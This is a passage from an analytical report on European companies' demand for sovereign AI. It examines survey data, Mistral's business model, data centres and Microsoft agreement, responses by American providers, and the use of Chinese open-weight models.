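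Small models can also learn routine procedures. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters to follow fixed procedures, such as a 55-step insurance process. The paper reports nearly the quality of a frontier model at about 1/65 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's price per token, with a training cost of $50 to $80 per procedure. The price per token assumes that the GPU is kept busy. A machine builder could train such a model to take spare-parts orders, but would have to retrain it whenever the procedure changed.

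Sending easy work to a cheaper model saves money whether or not that model is local. Suppose the machine builder uses a service at $4.50 per million tokens and finds that 80% of its requests are easy. Moving those requests to Mistral's service would cut the total bill from $37,800 to about $13,300. Moving them to the small local system would cut it to about $19,900, if two GPUs could handle the load. The company should choose the local system for requests it doesn't want to send outside the company.

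The remaining questions are both secret and difficult, such as why a spindle with the confidential bearing preload fails at high speed. When the local model fails to answer a question, the software must check the confidentiality label before passing the question to a stronger model. Otherwise, the most sensitive questions will be among the first sent outside the company. An engineer could sometimes replace the preload with a made-up value and ask a frontier model about the general problem. If the answer depends on the true value, the company can use a larger local model that takes several minutes to reply, or ask its own spindle experts.

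## What companies say and what they buy

A company can worry about American AI, and even plan to use less of it, while buying more. In the summer of 2026, 96% of German companies said they would prefer AI from German providers (IT Finanzmagazin, *Bitkom-Umfrage*, 2026). In the same telephone survey, 76% of the companies that used AI used ChatGPT, and none named Mistral (Bitkom, *KI aus China?*, 2026).

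### What companies say they want

Many of the most alarming figures come from firms that sell a remedy. Civo, a British cloud company, found that 83% of UK IT leaders worry that geopolitics may affect their control over their data (*83% of IT leaders concerned that geopolitical developments threaten control*). Capgemini, which sells advice on digital sovereignty and co-owns the Bleu cloud, reports in *Pragmatischer Weg zur digitalen Souveränität* that 93% of organisations worldwide discuss the subject at board level. These answers may well be honest, but respondents can say they are worried without spending any money on the problem.

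Chambers of commerce have less commercial interest in their survey results than vendors do. WKO's *Digitale Souveränität in Information und Consulting 2026* (2026), a survey by the Austrian chamber, found that 76% of information and consulting firms considered control over data "very important", but only 44% said the same about having a provider in Austria or the EU. This suggests that many firms would accept a provider outside the EU if they could keep control of their data. In Germany, most companies consider themselves largely or completely dependent on technology from outside the EU (DIHK's *Digital Sovereignty of German Businesses* (2026)).

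Bitkom's surveys are the most useful because it repeats them. Its members include German software companies and the big American ones, so it has no simple interest in favouring either country's AI, although it uses the results to lobby for investment in German AI. It asked roughly 600 companies with at least 20 employees which countries they would prefer to use AI from, allowing multiple answers. It first asked this in July and August 2025 (Bitkom's *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025)). The second round began on 6 July 2026, six days after the US government withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models.

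| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would prefer AI from Germany | 93% | 96% |
| Would prefer AI from France | 38% | 46% |
| Would prefer AI from the United States | 51% | 41% |
| Would prefer AI from China | 18% | 12% |
| Use ChatGPT (AI-using companies only) | 70% | 76% |
| Use Microsoft Copilot (AI-using companies only) | 28% | 35% |
| Use Google's Gemini (AI-using companies only) | 22% | 28% |

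The ten-point fall in preference for American AI is too large to be chance. The June order may have contributed, but German companies were already growing warier before it. In a separate Bitkom survey on cloud services, *Deutsche Cloud* (2026), which ended in mid-May, 64% of cloud users said US policy was forcing them to rethink their cloud strategy, up from 50% a year earlier.

The increases in use are less certain. Only about 220 of the companies in the 2025 survey used AI, so a six-point rise for one product could be due to chance. But use of all three American products rose, and there is no sign of companies leaving them.

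Companies' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Bitkom asked where they would like their cloud provider's servers to be, every company preferred Germany (Bitkom's *Unternehmen wollen Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026)). Because they all gave the same answer, it can't be used to predict which of them would pay for German hosting. When Bitkom asked about German AI and mentioned drawbacks such as a higher price or fewer functions, 64% of companies were unwilling to accept any.

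Companies seem slightly more flexible about cloud services. In the spring survey, 37% said they would accept some drawback for a cloud that processes data only in Germany and protects it from foreign access, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 12% would pay 10 to 20% more, up from 7%. OpenAI's 10% surcharge for European processing and Delos's 15% markup both fall in that range, so even these modest premiums would put most buyers off.

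In the same survey, 61% of companies called the provider's home country a "must-have", while 40% said the same of low cost. Yet 58% refused to accept any drawback for a protected German cloud. Since 61% and 58% add up to more than 100%, some companies must have given both of these conflicting answers.

### What they say they will do

Gartner, which sells research and advice, surveyed 241 IT leaders in western Europe between May and July 2025, and 61% said geopolitical factors would increase their reliance on local or regional cloud providers (Gartner (2025)). Asanti, which rents out data centre space in the UK, surveyed British IT leaders and found that 45% of those who used US public clouds planned to limit their data's exposure to US jurisdiction (Digitalisation World's *UK IT leaders shift cloud strategy over data sovereignty concerns*).

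CUDO Compute, which sells computing power for AI, commissioned one of the most quoted surveys. The polling company Censuswide asked more than 700 senior AI decision-makers in the UK, the US and Europe, including 200 in the UK. IT Brief UK's *One in five UK firms move AI workloads abroad over power costs* (2026) gives the main British results:

- 46% said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI workloads in their home market, compared with 36% of the whole sample.
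- 43% said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.
- 31% said they were prioritising sovereign or regionally controlled computing even at a higher cost.
- 20% had already moved AI workloads out of the UK because of high power costs.

The first two figures come from different questions, and with 200 respondents each has a margin of error of about seven points, so the narrow lead for sovereignty doesn't show that it matters more than cost. A company that wants to stay in Britain but would leave if electricity became too expensive could agree with both statements. Only the last figure is about something companies had already done, and there cost outweighed sovereignty.

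CUDO's chief executive concluded that Britain needs more infrastructure, which would benefit CUDO because it sells computing power. The survey also combined some motives that would have been better separated. According to ITPro's *UK firms ponder offshoring AI workloads as energy costs surge*, 45% of British respondents and 33% of European ones said sovereignty, regulatory compliance or national security was driving their decisions. A bank that wants to satisfy its supervisor would give the same answer as a manufacturer that distrusts the US government.

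Even companies that sincerely plan to change providers take a long time to do it. Among German companies that use cloud services, 34% have changed provider and 20% firmly intend to, while 43% want to stay where they are. The most common obstacle, named by 59%, is lock-in, such as difficulty exporting data. 43% of companies see no European equivalent of the American hyperscalers for their needs. Some of those who told Gartner in 2025 that they would rely more on local providers may be waiting for a contract to end.

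### Where the money goes

European cloud providers' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to both the Commission and Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their local revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, from roughly €3 billion to €9 billion, but the whole market grew sixfold to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of it, while SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the European leaders, had 2% each.

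These shares seem inconsistent with the Joint Research Centre's statement that US firms control over 90% of the EU market, so the two probably define the market differently. Synergy counts rented computing power, development platforms and private clouds that a provider hosts. If the machine builder bought its own server to run an open-weight model, Synergy would not count that spending. It also would not count a subscription to a finished application such as ChatGPT.

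There is little newer data. In June 2026 the Commission still put European providers' share of the cloud market at around 15%, and it wants that to reach 30% by 2035 (Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*). Their share would have to grow by about 8% a year to get there. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) cites a forecast that the market will grow 16% a year until 2030, so European providers would have to grow about 25% a year.

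The consultancy also notes that few public sources show how European providers are doing, and it relies on Synergy for the stable 15%. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026), from the trade magazine speicherguide.de, reports a similar lack of data on storage. It says that American suppliers rarely publish usable figures for Europe, and that the AI boom in the United States can hide a shift in their European business. In November, Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reported that European buyers were turning more to local providers, but that the three American companies still largely dominated. European providers might have gained a percentage point or two of market share since June without anyone measuring it.

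Mistral has found paying customers. Asplund of Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* that Mistral's annualised revenue reached $400 million in January 2026, about 20 times the figure a year earlier. (Annualised revenue is roughly the latest month's subscription income multiplied by twelve.) Asplund lists HSBC, BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies, Stellantis and the shipping company CMA CGM among Mistral's customers.

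Anthropic is far bigger than Mistral. Asplund puts its annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, and Mistral's is less than 3% of that. Anthropic says its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year, as Birchall reported in June. Asplund estimates that its worldwide revenue also grew about ninefold in the year to February. If worries about sovereignty had been deterring European buyers, revenue would probably have grown more slowly in this region than elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the region includes the Gulf states, but it shows no sign of European reluctance before the June order.

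Mistral could earn $400 million even though no German company in Bitkom's survey used it, partly because Bitkom's percentages count companies rather than money. A workshop with 25 employees counts as much as a bank with 200,000, and Mistral sells mainly to large organisations, many of them French. The sample also included so few companies that use AI that Mistral's true share among such companies in Germany could be around 1% without Bitkom finding a single customer.

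Few German companies say they use open-weight models. In a Bitkom survey, 8% of AI-using companies said they used Meta's Llama, 2% DeepSeek and 1% Alibaba's Qwen. These figures may be too low, because Bitkom asked which AI applications companies used, and a company may not know which model a product runs on. The internet industry association eco found that more than half of AI-using companies develop existing models further for their own applications (*Der Deutschland Case*, 2026). But companies can also customise closed models through their providers, so this doesn't show that half of them use open weights.

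### Four companies that mix their models

At a technology fair in Paris the week after the June order, executives from several large European companies told Reuters about their AI suppliers. Siemens said it used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, Nvidia's Nemotron, and other American and European models (Marchandon, *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). Cedrik Neike, who runs its industrial software and automation business, gave flexibility as the reason and warned against confusing sovereignty with self-sufficiency. Siemens didn't tell Reuters whether it runs the Chinese models itself or uses their developers' services, which would send its data to China.

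Renault is a Mistral customer, but it also works with Google, Microsoft, DeepSeek and the French software company Dataiku, so it can hardly count as a company that has left American AI. It uses both open-weight and closed models, though it said it wasn't yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way. A spokesperson said the sharply rising cost of tokens was pushing the company to adapt.

Orange is the clearest example of a company that talks about control. It says its infrastructure can run any open-source model, including Chinese ones, and compares this to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. It told Reuters that the restrictions on Anthropic showed how important it is for Europe to have a service that "will never be switched off on a whim". But Orange sells cloud services and owns half of Bleu, so its public statements are partly advertising. It also expects executives to be "obsessed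 with cost per token" by the end of the year.

London-based HSBC announced in December 2025 that it would run Mistral's commercial models on its own systems. It mostly talked about saving employees time on tasks such as financial analysis and translation. HSBC may also have wanted control, since it handles confidential client data. But an American open-weight model could have given it much of the same control, which makes it harder to say how much Mistral's nationality mattered.

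ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, is a weaker example because it led Mistral's latest large funding round and so has a shareholder's reasons to be a customer.

According to The Innovator, several of Europe's largest corporations and governments went further at the same fair, announcing that they were dropping contracts with US technology providers in favour of European ones. Such announcements show more commitment than a survey answer, but a company could announce a €1 million European contract while renewing a €50 million American one without publicity.

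### Did sovereignty cause the purchase?

Siemens, Renault and Orange all said they were already mixing models when the order came, so the order can't explain their original choice. Earlier worries about American power might explain it, but so might several ordinary business reasons, which would lead to many of the same purchases.

Price is the simplest explanation. For the machine builder's assistant, Mistral's service would cost less than a fifth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched to save money might still tell a reporter that it did so for Europe, since that sounds better. But price can't explain why a company would pay more for European hosting of a model it could rent from Amazon.

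Customisation explains well why companies such as Siemens would want open-weight models, since a company can keep the weights it has fine-tuned. It does not explain why anyone would insist on European models, because a company that only wanted customisation would choose Mistral, Qwen or Llama depending on which did the job best.

Latency, the delay before an answer arrives, is a reason to choose a nearby server. It can matter for a robot that needs an instruction within a fraction of a second, but hardly matters for a document assistant that takes several seconds to write its answer. Latency also doesn't explain a preference for European ownership, because Amazon's servers in Frankfurt are just as near.

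Bargaining power is the hardest motive to separate from sovereignty. If Renault can move its work from Google to Mistral within a month, it can push back when Google raises its prices, and it can also keep working if the US government cuts off Google's models. A company that only wants a better price could bargain with two American providers, but one that fears a cut-off needs at least one model that the US government can't switch off. Siemens and Renault both have such models, which is consistent with that fear, but Mistral and the Chinese models are also cheap, so the companies may have chosen them for their price.

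Some evidence suggests that companies were moving work out of public clouds before the current worries about sovereignty. In October 2024, before Donald Trump's re-election, Asanti found that 91% of organisations were moving at least some applications back to their own premises or to rented data centre space. Their reasons included high recurring costs (41%), limited control and customisation (39%) and slow data transfer for real-time applications (36%). Asanti profits from such moves, so the 91% figure may be inflated, but because it sells sovereignty, it had little reason to exaggerate these other motives.

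I think sovereignty rarely decides a purchase alone. It seems to help a European provider mostly when its product is about as good and as cheap as the American one. It probably also persuades companies to keep a second model ready, which costs little. This fits Bitkom's finding that almost everyone prefers German AI but most won't give anything up for it. Marc Warner of Faculty says most of the executives he speaks to still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. But companies rarely publish what they pay or which offers they rejected, so this is a judgement from indirect evidence.

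Better data could settle much of this:

- **Prices paid for the same model.** Suppose an American-owned and a European-owned host in Frankfurt both offer the same open-weight model, and the European one charges 15% more. Quality and distance are equal, so customers who choose the European host are probably paying for its ownership, unless they prefer its support or already have a contract there.
- **Take-up of surcharges.** OpenAI knows how many of its eligible European customers pay 10% extra for European processing. That number would show how many value location at that price, though it would say nothing about ownership.
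- **Sales before and after June 2026, by region.** If Mistral's sales to European manufacturers rose by 60% in the following year and its sales to American ones by 45%, better models and lower prices could explain the growth that both groups shared. The extra 15 points would be a rough estimate of the effect of European concerns.
- **Experiments with realistic offers.** A researcher could show purchasing managers pairs of offers and vary the price, quality and owner at random. Their choices would show how much extra they would pay for a European owner, without asking them directly whether sovereignty matters.

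Tender records would help too, because they often include losing bids. But they mostly cover public bodies, which may soon have to give bids points for using European technology, whatever their staff prefer.

### Why regulated companies may differ

Unlike the machine builder, a bank that buys an American model may have to prepare a risk assessment and exit plan under DORA. If a second, self-hosted model makes that work easier, the bank may be willing to pay much more for it than it would just to answer employees' questions. A large bank probably also has staff who already run servers, which makes self-hosting cheaper.

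HSBC and BNP Paribas fit this pattern, but this doesn't prove that regulation caused their purchases. Banks also have large budgets, old data centres and a lot of confidential text, which could explain the purchases too. Comparing banks that DORA covers with similar banks outside the EU, before and after January 2025, would help test this. If only the EU banks started buying European or self-hosted models, the rules would be a likely cause.

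Averages across all companies can hide demand of this kind. Suppose 5% of companies are banks, hospitals and defence suppliers that would pay twice as much for a model under their own control, and the other 95% would pay nothing extra. In a survey, companies would be willing to pay only 5% extra on average. But if the first group accounted for 30% of AI spending, a European provider could build a good business by serving only those companies.

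## How model providers compete for these customers

Mistral has built its business around banks, defence suppliers and other customers that will pay for control. It is a French company that answers first to French courts, an advantage American rivals can't match by improving their products. American providers have responded with open-weight models, software for customers' own machines and, in Microsoft's case, a multibillion-dollar agreement with Mistral. Chinese developers have also gained, because a company that runs a model on its own server has less reason to care where the model came from.

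### What a European owner is worth

A US provider can copy a rival's features within months and cut its prices overnight, but it remains a US company even if it runs a data centre in Frankfurt. It could let an independent European company run the service, as Google does with S3NS in France, but it would then give up control and part of the revenue.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, was using this argument well before the June order against Anthropic. In 2025 he warned a London audience about US companies "having the keys" to their models, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. He also conceded in June 2026 that "we do not yet own the best language models", so Mistral was asking customers to accept a somewhat weaker model in return for control.

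Mistral's service would cost the machine builder about $30,600 a month less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an hour of work costs $60, that saving disappears once each employee loses 17 more seconds a day with Mistral's model than with Claude. Protection against cut-offs raises this break-even point by less than a second if a cut-off like June's happens once in 20 years, and by about seven seconds if it happens every two years. For ordinary document search, then, European ownership makes up for only a small difference in quality.

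A European model is worth far more to a customer that can't use an American provider at all. Suppose a turbine maker's contract forbids a machine builder to send drawings to any US-controlled company. Mistral then doesn't compete with Claude for work on those drawings, and even a mediocre assistant may be worth a high price.

Other European companies have the same advantage, which limits what Mistral can charge. Deutsche Telekom or OVHcloud could rent the machine builder a server to run an open-weight model, possibly one of Mistral's own. Mistral's low list prices suggest that being European currently brings it customers rather than a higher price per token. It may earn a premium on large private contracts, whose prices companies rarely disclose.

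### Earning money from open models

Mistral promoted Large 4, its October model, for programming and cyber-defence on an organisation's own computers, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). A customer that downloads an open model and runs it without help may bring in little or no money. Mistral instead earns money from private deployments, annual software licences, implementation work and computing power, according to Sacra's *Mistral Pivoting to Sovereign Platform*.

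Mistral also sells a product called Forge for training and testing custom models. If the machine builder bought this kind of help, Mistral could adapt a model to the builder's test reports and install it behind the builder's firewall. A provider that never lets its weights leave its own data centres can't offer this. But the machine builder might come to depend on Mistral's engineers and tools, even if it could keep the weights.

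Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, said in September that the company had more than 125 customers and was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by year's end (Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). If all of that revenue came from those customers, they would pay an average of at most $8 million each. The machine builder would pay about $86,000 a year. It could still get good service, but it shouldn't expect Mistral to treat it like Airbus or HSBC.

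Governments are especially attractive customers. Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack* argues that military and public contracts give Mistral access to budgets that states reserve for suppliers under European control. France has promised every civil servant an assistant that runs on Mistral's models, and Mistral has a five-year contract to bring AI into the country's nuclear operations. Governments have a stronger reason than a manufacturer to accept a weaker model, but poor performance can matter to them too. The Next Web cites Estonian researchers who ranked Mistral's top model around 47th out of 60 at filtering Russian disinformation.

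### Data centres that customers pay for in advance

Mistral is also building data centres so that it can host customers who want a European provider. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a site near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of power (Ecostylia's *$830 million, 13,800 Nvidia chips, 44 megawatts*). It announced another 10 megawatts at Les Ulis, also near Paris (RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres*), and plans to invest $1.43 billion in Sweden (Technology Magazine's *Microsoft and Mistral to Boost European Sovereign AI*).

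Mistral aims to have a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, about 23 times that of its first site. If each megawatt costs as much as Mistral borrowed per megawatt for that site, a gigawatt would cost about $19 billion. The cost could be higher, because the loan may not have covered the whole site.

Lenders are more willing to finance a data centre when customers have already promised to use it. Mistral therefore introduced European Compute Units in August (*In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, Mistral AI, 2026). A company commits to buying capacity for several years and gets access to infrastructure that Mistral builds, and it can switch between the services on Mistral's cloud as its needs change. Mistral adds up the commitments to help decide how much to build and where.

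If 50 companies each committed €10 million a year for five years, Mistral could show its lenders €2.5 billion of expected income. No single company could justify a data centre of that size, and all of them would get capacity while chips are scarce. The heads of ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts endorsed Mistral's plans. The announcement doesn't give the price of a unit or the size of any commitment.

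Customers who make a five-year commitment take on some of Mistral's risk. Prices can fall quickly, so a company that fixed its price in 2026 could be paying far more than the market price by 2029. A buyer should ask whether the unit price falls with the market and whether it can resell capacity it doesn't need. The commitment also fits poorly with the promise in Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability".

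### Mistral's shareholders

ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 for about 11% of the shares. It led a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion (Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025)). The investment gave Mistral a large European industrial shareholder that was also a customer.

A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung of South Korea led the round with PSG Equity, an American investment firm, and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. ASML took part again, as did Nvidia, several American venture capital firms and funds that BlackRock manages. StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026) describes the two rounds as a continued effort to keep strong European influence over the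 company's capital.

Even with its €3 billion funding round, Mistral remains much smaller than its American rivals. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion at the time, about 40 times as much as Mistral. In *Sovereign AI Surges with Mistral’s €3B Round*, Lundy notes that each big US cloud company routinely spends tens of billions a year on hardware, and concludes that Mistral can't win by competing on computing power alone. He thinks it should instead specialise in managing several models for customers with strict requirements.

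### The July 2026 agreement with Microsoft

Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's latest Vera Rubin GPUs in Europe, and Microsoft has committed to using part of the new capacity for AI development and its own cloud services (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026). Several headlines said that Microsoft would fund Mistral's expansion, but the companies describe something closer to a large order. They call it a "multibillion dollar commitment" (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026) but didn't disclose the exact value or the amount of computing power (Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*).

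The agreement also gives Mistral a sales channel. Microsoft now offers two Mistral models, Medium 3.5 and the document reader OCR 4, in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Medium 3.5 is also available in Copilot Studio. Customers can run Mistral's models on their own hardware through Azure Local, with or without a connection to Microsoft. The two companies plan to approach large customers together, pay for trial projects and give out Azure credits.

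Microsoft gains European capacity and a European model to offer customers who are uneasy about American models. 李 reports in *微软再度加码欧洲AI布局* that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said Europeans could rely on Mistral's models instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Smith explained that Microsoft earns money from the cloud service and Mistral from the use of its models, so Microsoft still gets paid whichever model an Azure customer chooses.

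Microsoft and Mistral became partners in February 2024, when Microsoft put Mistral's models on Azure and invested €15 million. The European Commission then said it would analyse the agreement (ITPro's *Microsoft’s Mistral AI partnership has EU regulators concerned*). The 2026 agreement gives Microsoft no new shares. Stanciuc (2026) interprets this as a careful response to EU regulators in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Microsoft also did not invest in Mistral's September funding round.

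### How independent is Mistral?

Mistral's American shareholders are a smaller problem than they may seem, because a small minority shareholder normally can't order the company to hand over prompts or stop a service, and a US court would ask who controls the data. The shareholdings could still affect certification. SecNumCloud, for instance, caps non-EU shareholdings, and Mistral's list of investors doesn't show how close the company is to the cap.

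The Microsoft agreement matters more, because who sells a model can determine whether a US order reaches the customer's data. Azure customers will be able to build software in Mistral's French data centres. Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* describes these as an alternative to US-controlled infrastructure. But if the machine builder buys the service from Microsoft, and Microsoft's systems handle its prompts, a US court can order Microsoft to produce whatever it stores. Microsoft need not receive any data if the machine builder buys directly from Mistral or runs the weights itself.

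Mistral could also become too dependent on Microsoft as a customer. If Microsoft used 40% of a new data centre and left when its contract ended, Mistral would still have to repay its lenders, and might have to raise prices or cut research. The US government could cause the same problem by forbidding Microsoft to continue. Microsoft's share is undisclosed, so outsiders can't judge how likely this is to hurt Mistral.

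Mistral's growth depends on American hardware as well. Its site at Les Ulis uses Nvidia chips, Dell equipment and data software from Vast Data, another US company. Forkast argues that European public money and defence budgets are therefore subsidising a "US hardware-centric ecosystem". This fairly describes where much of the money goes, but it overstates the loss of control, because Nvidia doesn't receive the prompts its chips process. A US export ban could still stop Mistral from reaching a gigawatt of capacity.

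Mistral's definition of sovereignty partly avoids these questions. In September the company listed four elements: data that stay inside the customer's boundaries, models the customer can control and adapt, private and predictable computing power, and systems the customer can audit. The list doesn't include the nationality of the supplier or its shareholders, so a US company could meet much of the definition by installing an open-weight model in a customer's building.

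### How the American companies have responded

OpenAI offers data processing in Europe at a surcharge and works with SAP on a service for German public employees. It has also published open-weight models, with the recent ones starting with gpt-oss in August 2025. Sacra links these models, along with aggressive pricing, to OpenAI's loss of business customers to competitors. OpenAI has a reason not to release a free model as good as its best paid one, because it would lose sales.

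Google lets customers run Gemini, a closed model, on equipment in their own buildings, which Sacra says competes directly with Mistral's private deployments in Europe. A manufacturer can keep its prompts on site without having to settle for an open-weight model. It still needs Google's permission and updates, so its secrets are better protected than its access to the service, which a US order could disrupt.

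Anthropic doesn't let customers install its weights on their premises. It competes on the quality of its models, which it sells through the big cloud providers. Its main concession to cautious customers is a system that keeps stored prompts in the customer's own cloud account. An offline installation would be harder for Anthropic to offer, because it couldn't monitor for misuse there, and anyone who stole the weights would have its most valuable product.

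The hyperscalers are the least threatened by European models, since they can rent out the computers that run them. They lose business only when a customer leaves their clouds. They offer sovereign clouds and software for customers' own hardware to prevent that. Microsoft is also increasing its European data centre capacity by 40% over two years. Demand for local hosting may bring the hyperscalers new business as well as new competitors.

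Nvidia profits from self-hosting because each company that runs its own model needs chips. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site from which engineers download most open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to tighten Nvidia's grip on AI software and tools. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, and has promised to keep the site open to the community and compatible with rival chips (The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*). That compatibility matters to a machine builder that wants to use AMD chips one day.

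### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, a Canadian developer, resembles Mistral more than the large American companies do. It sells mainly to businesses and governments, installs its models in their private systems and designs some of them to run on only a few GPUs. It can also tell Europeans that it isn't a US company. But Canada has its own powers to demand data, as OVHcloud's dispute with a Canadian court shows.

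Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg was once Germany's main hope for a large language model. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding. Less than a year later it shifted its focus from competing with the largest models to building software that helps companies and public bodies use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European model was not enough to sustain a business.

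In April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they would combine under Cohere's leadership. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl and already an Aleph Alpha shareholder, agreed to invest. Schwarz also runs a cloud business, which can provide German hosting. But Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known model developer, would no longer be an independent German company.

Aleph Alpha's history is good evidence that being European is not enough for a model provider to succeed. The company had sympathetic politicians, well-known industrial investors and a home market that Mistral now wants, but it didn't have a model that kept up with the leading ones.

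### Why self-hosting helps Chinese developers

If the machine builder runs downloaded weights on its own server, the model's developer never sees the prompts, so the builder can choose the model that works best for its money. The best open-weight models are Chinese. A German company worried about American providers can therefore choose DeepSeek or Qwen as easily as Mistral.

A company that says it "uses DeepSeek" may mean very different things:

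| How a company uses a Chinese model | Who receives the prompts | Who could most directly demand them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The developer, often on servers in China | Chinese authorities |
| A European host, such as Mistral with GLM-5.2 | The host and possibly its sub-processors | Authorities where the host operates |
| Downloaded weights on the company's own server | Nobody outside the company | Authorities with power over the company itself |

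DeepSeek's hosted service is a poor choice for confidential drawings. Its privacy policy says it stores users' data in China, where the law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal because it transferred personal data to China. These risks don't apply to a copy of the model on a disconnected German server, although the copy may still have biases or hidden weaknesses.

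Chinese developers may earn nothing from a copy of their freely released models, but they can still benefit, because engineers learn the models, build tools for them and may later buy a hosted service or a larger model. Free weights also hurt their competitors. If any host can offer a Chinese model such as GLM for little more than the cost of running it, Mistral will struggle to charge much for a model of similar quality.

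Mistral decided to offer GLM-5.2 itself. The model's developer, Z.ai, has been on a US export blacklist since January 2025, which restricts what American companies may supply to it but doesn't forbid anyone to run its published weights. Mistral says the decision gives customers more choice, letting them use the Chinese model with the same regional controls as Mistral's own. It probably also had commercial reasons. Large 4 was still more than two months away, and customers who wanted a stronger open model might otherwise have gone to another host. Mistral also needs to keep its new data centres in use, whoever developed the models they run.

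Offering GLM makes Mistral more useful as a host but less distinctive as a developer. A customer that runs GLM through Mistral is paying for French jurisdiction and Mistral's service, and other European hosts can offer a similar combination.

American companies are choosing Chinese models too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The companies like these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform well. The chairs call the trend a security risk and recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

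Airbnb and DoorDash are American companies that use Chinese model weights, which weakens the theory that fear of the US government explains most European interest in them. The two chairs' recommendations aren't law, but they could affect the machine builder through its customers. If its Ohio office supplies a federal contractor, the contractor might one day ask whether any Chinese model helped design the parts.

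The chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. That estimate seems too long for an assistant that can send the same prompts to another model after a few weeks of testing. It is more plausible for a company that has fine-tuned a Chinese model for dozens of products, because its adapters won't work with a different model.

### More suppliers and easier switching

Open weights make it cheaper to enter the market. A hosting company can download a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and compete on price, location and support. Customers that insist on a European-owned provider give European hosts some protection from the hyperscalers while those hosts grow. Deutsche Telekom, OVHcloud and now Mistral sell computing power for AI. Google and Microsoft have made their products easier to run on customers' premises.

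Competition has grown less among developers than among hosts. Training a frontier model is still extremely expensive. Aleph Alpha gave up trying, and StorageNewsletter calls Mistral arguably the only European contender. The same demand can therefore produce a dozen European hosts but only one European developer. European buyers still have other options, because the hosts can also run American and Chinese open models.

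Switching is easiest when several hosts run the same open model. If one host raises its price, the machine builder can send its prompts to another, check that the answers are the same and switch.

Providers have reasons to make switching harder again. A custom model may depend on its developer's tools, a European Compute Unit commits the customer for years, and Azure credits can only be spent on Azure. Lock-in was already the most common obstacle to changing cloud providers in Bitkom's spring survey, though open models may cause less of it than cloud services in general.

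### Smaller markets and duplicated data centres

Splitting the market by region leaves each developer with fewer customers to cover its fixed costs. Suppose a model costs €600 million to develop. With 2,000 large customers worldwide, the developer needs €300,000 from each to recover the money. If other regions also insist on local models and the developer can sell only to 400 customers in Europe, it needs €1.5 million from each. It would have to charge more or train a cheaper, weaker model.

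In a policy paper, Mistral AI complains that Europe's 27 sets of rules can make expanding from Berlin to Paris feel harder than entering the whole US market, and calls for more demand for European AI. Mistral is also growing in Asia and North America, and in August it announced a collaboration with HUMAIN to offer sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia (Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026)). It would lose out if every region preferred its own developers as strongly as Mistral wants Europe to.

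Open weights reduce the cost of serving each region separately, because regions have to duplicate the hosting but not the training. A French developer's model, for example, can run in Riyadh or Seoul under local control. Lundy expects the market to divide into cheap global clouds and more expensive regional ones with stronger protection, which would leave most ordinary work on the global clouds.

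Duplicating hosting across regions wastes money when chips sit idle. If Europe and Asia each need 100 servers at their busiest hour but only 40 while the other is busiest, shared data centres could manage with 140 servers, while separate ones need 200. Amazon plans to spend billions on its separate sovereign cloud, which suggests how expensive separation can become, though it would probably have needed much of that capacity anyway.

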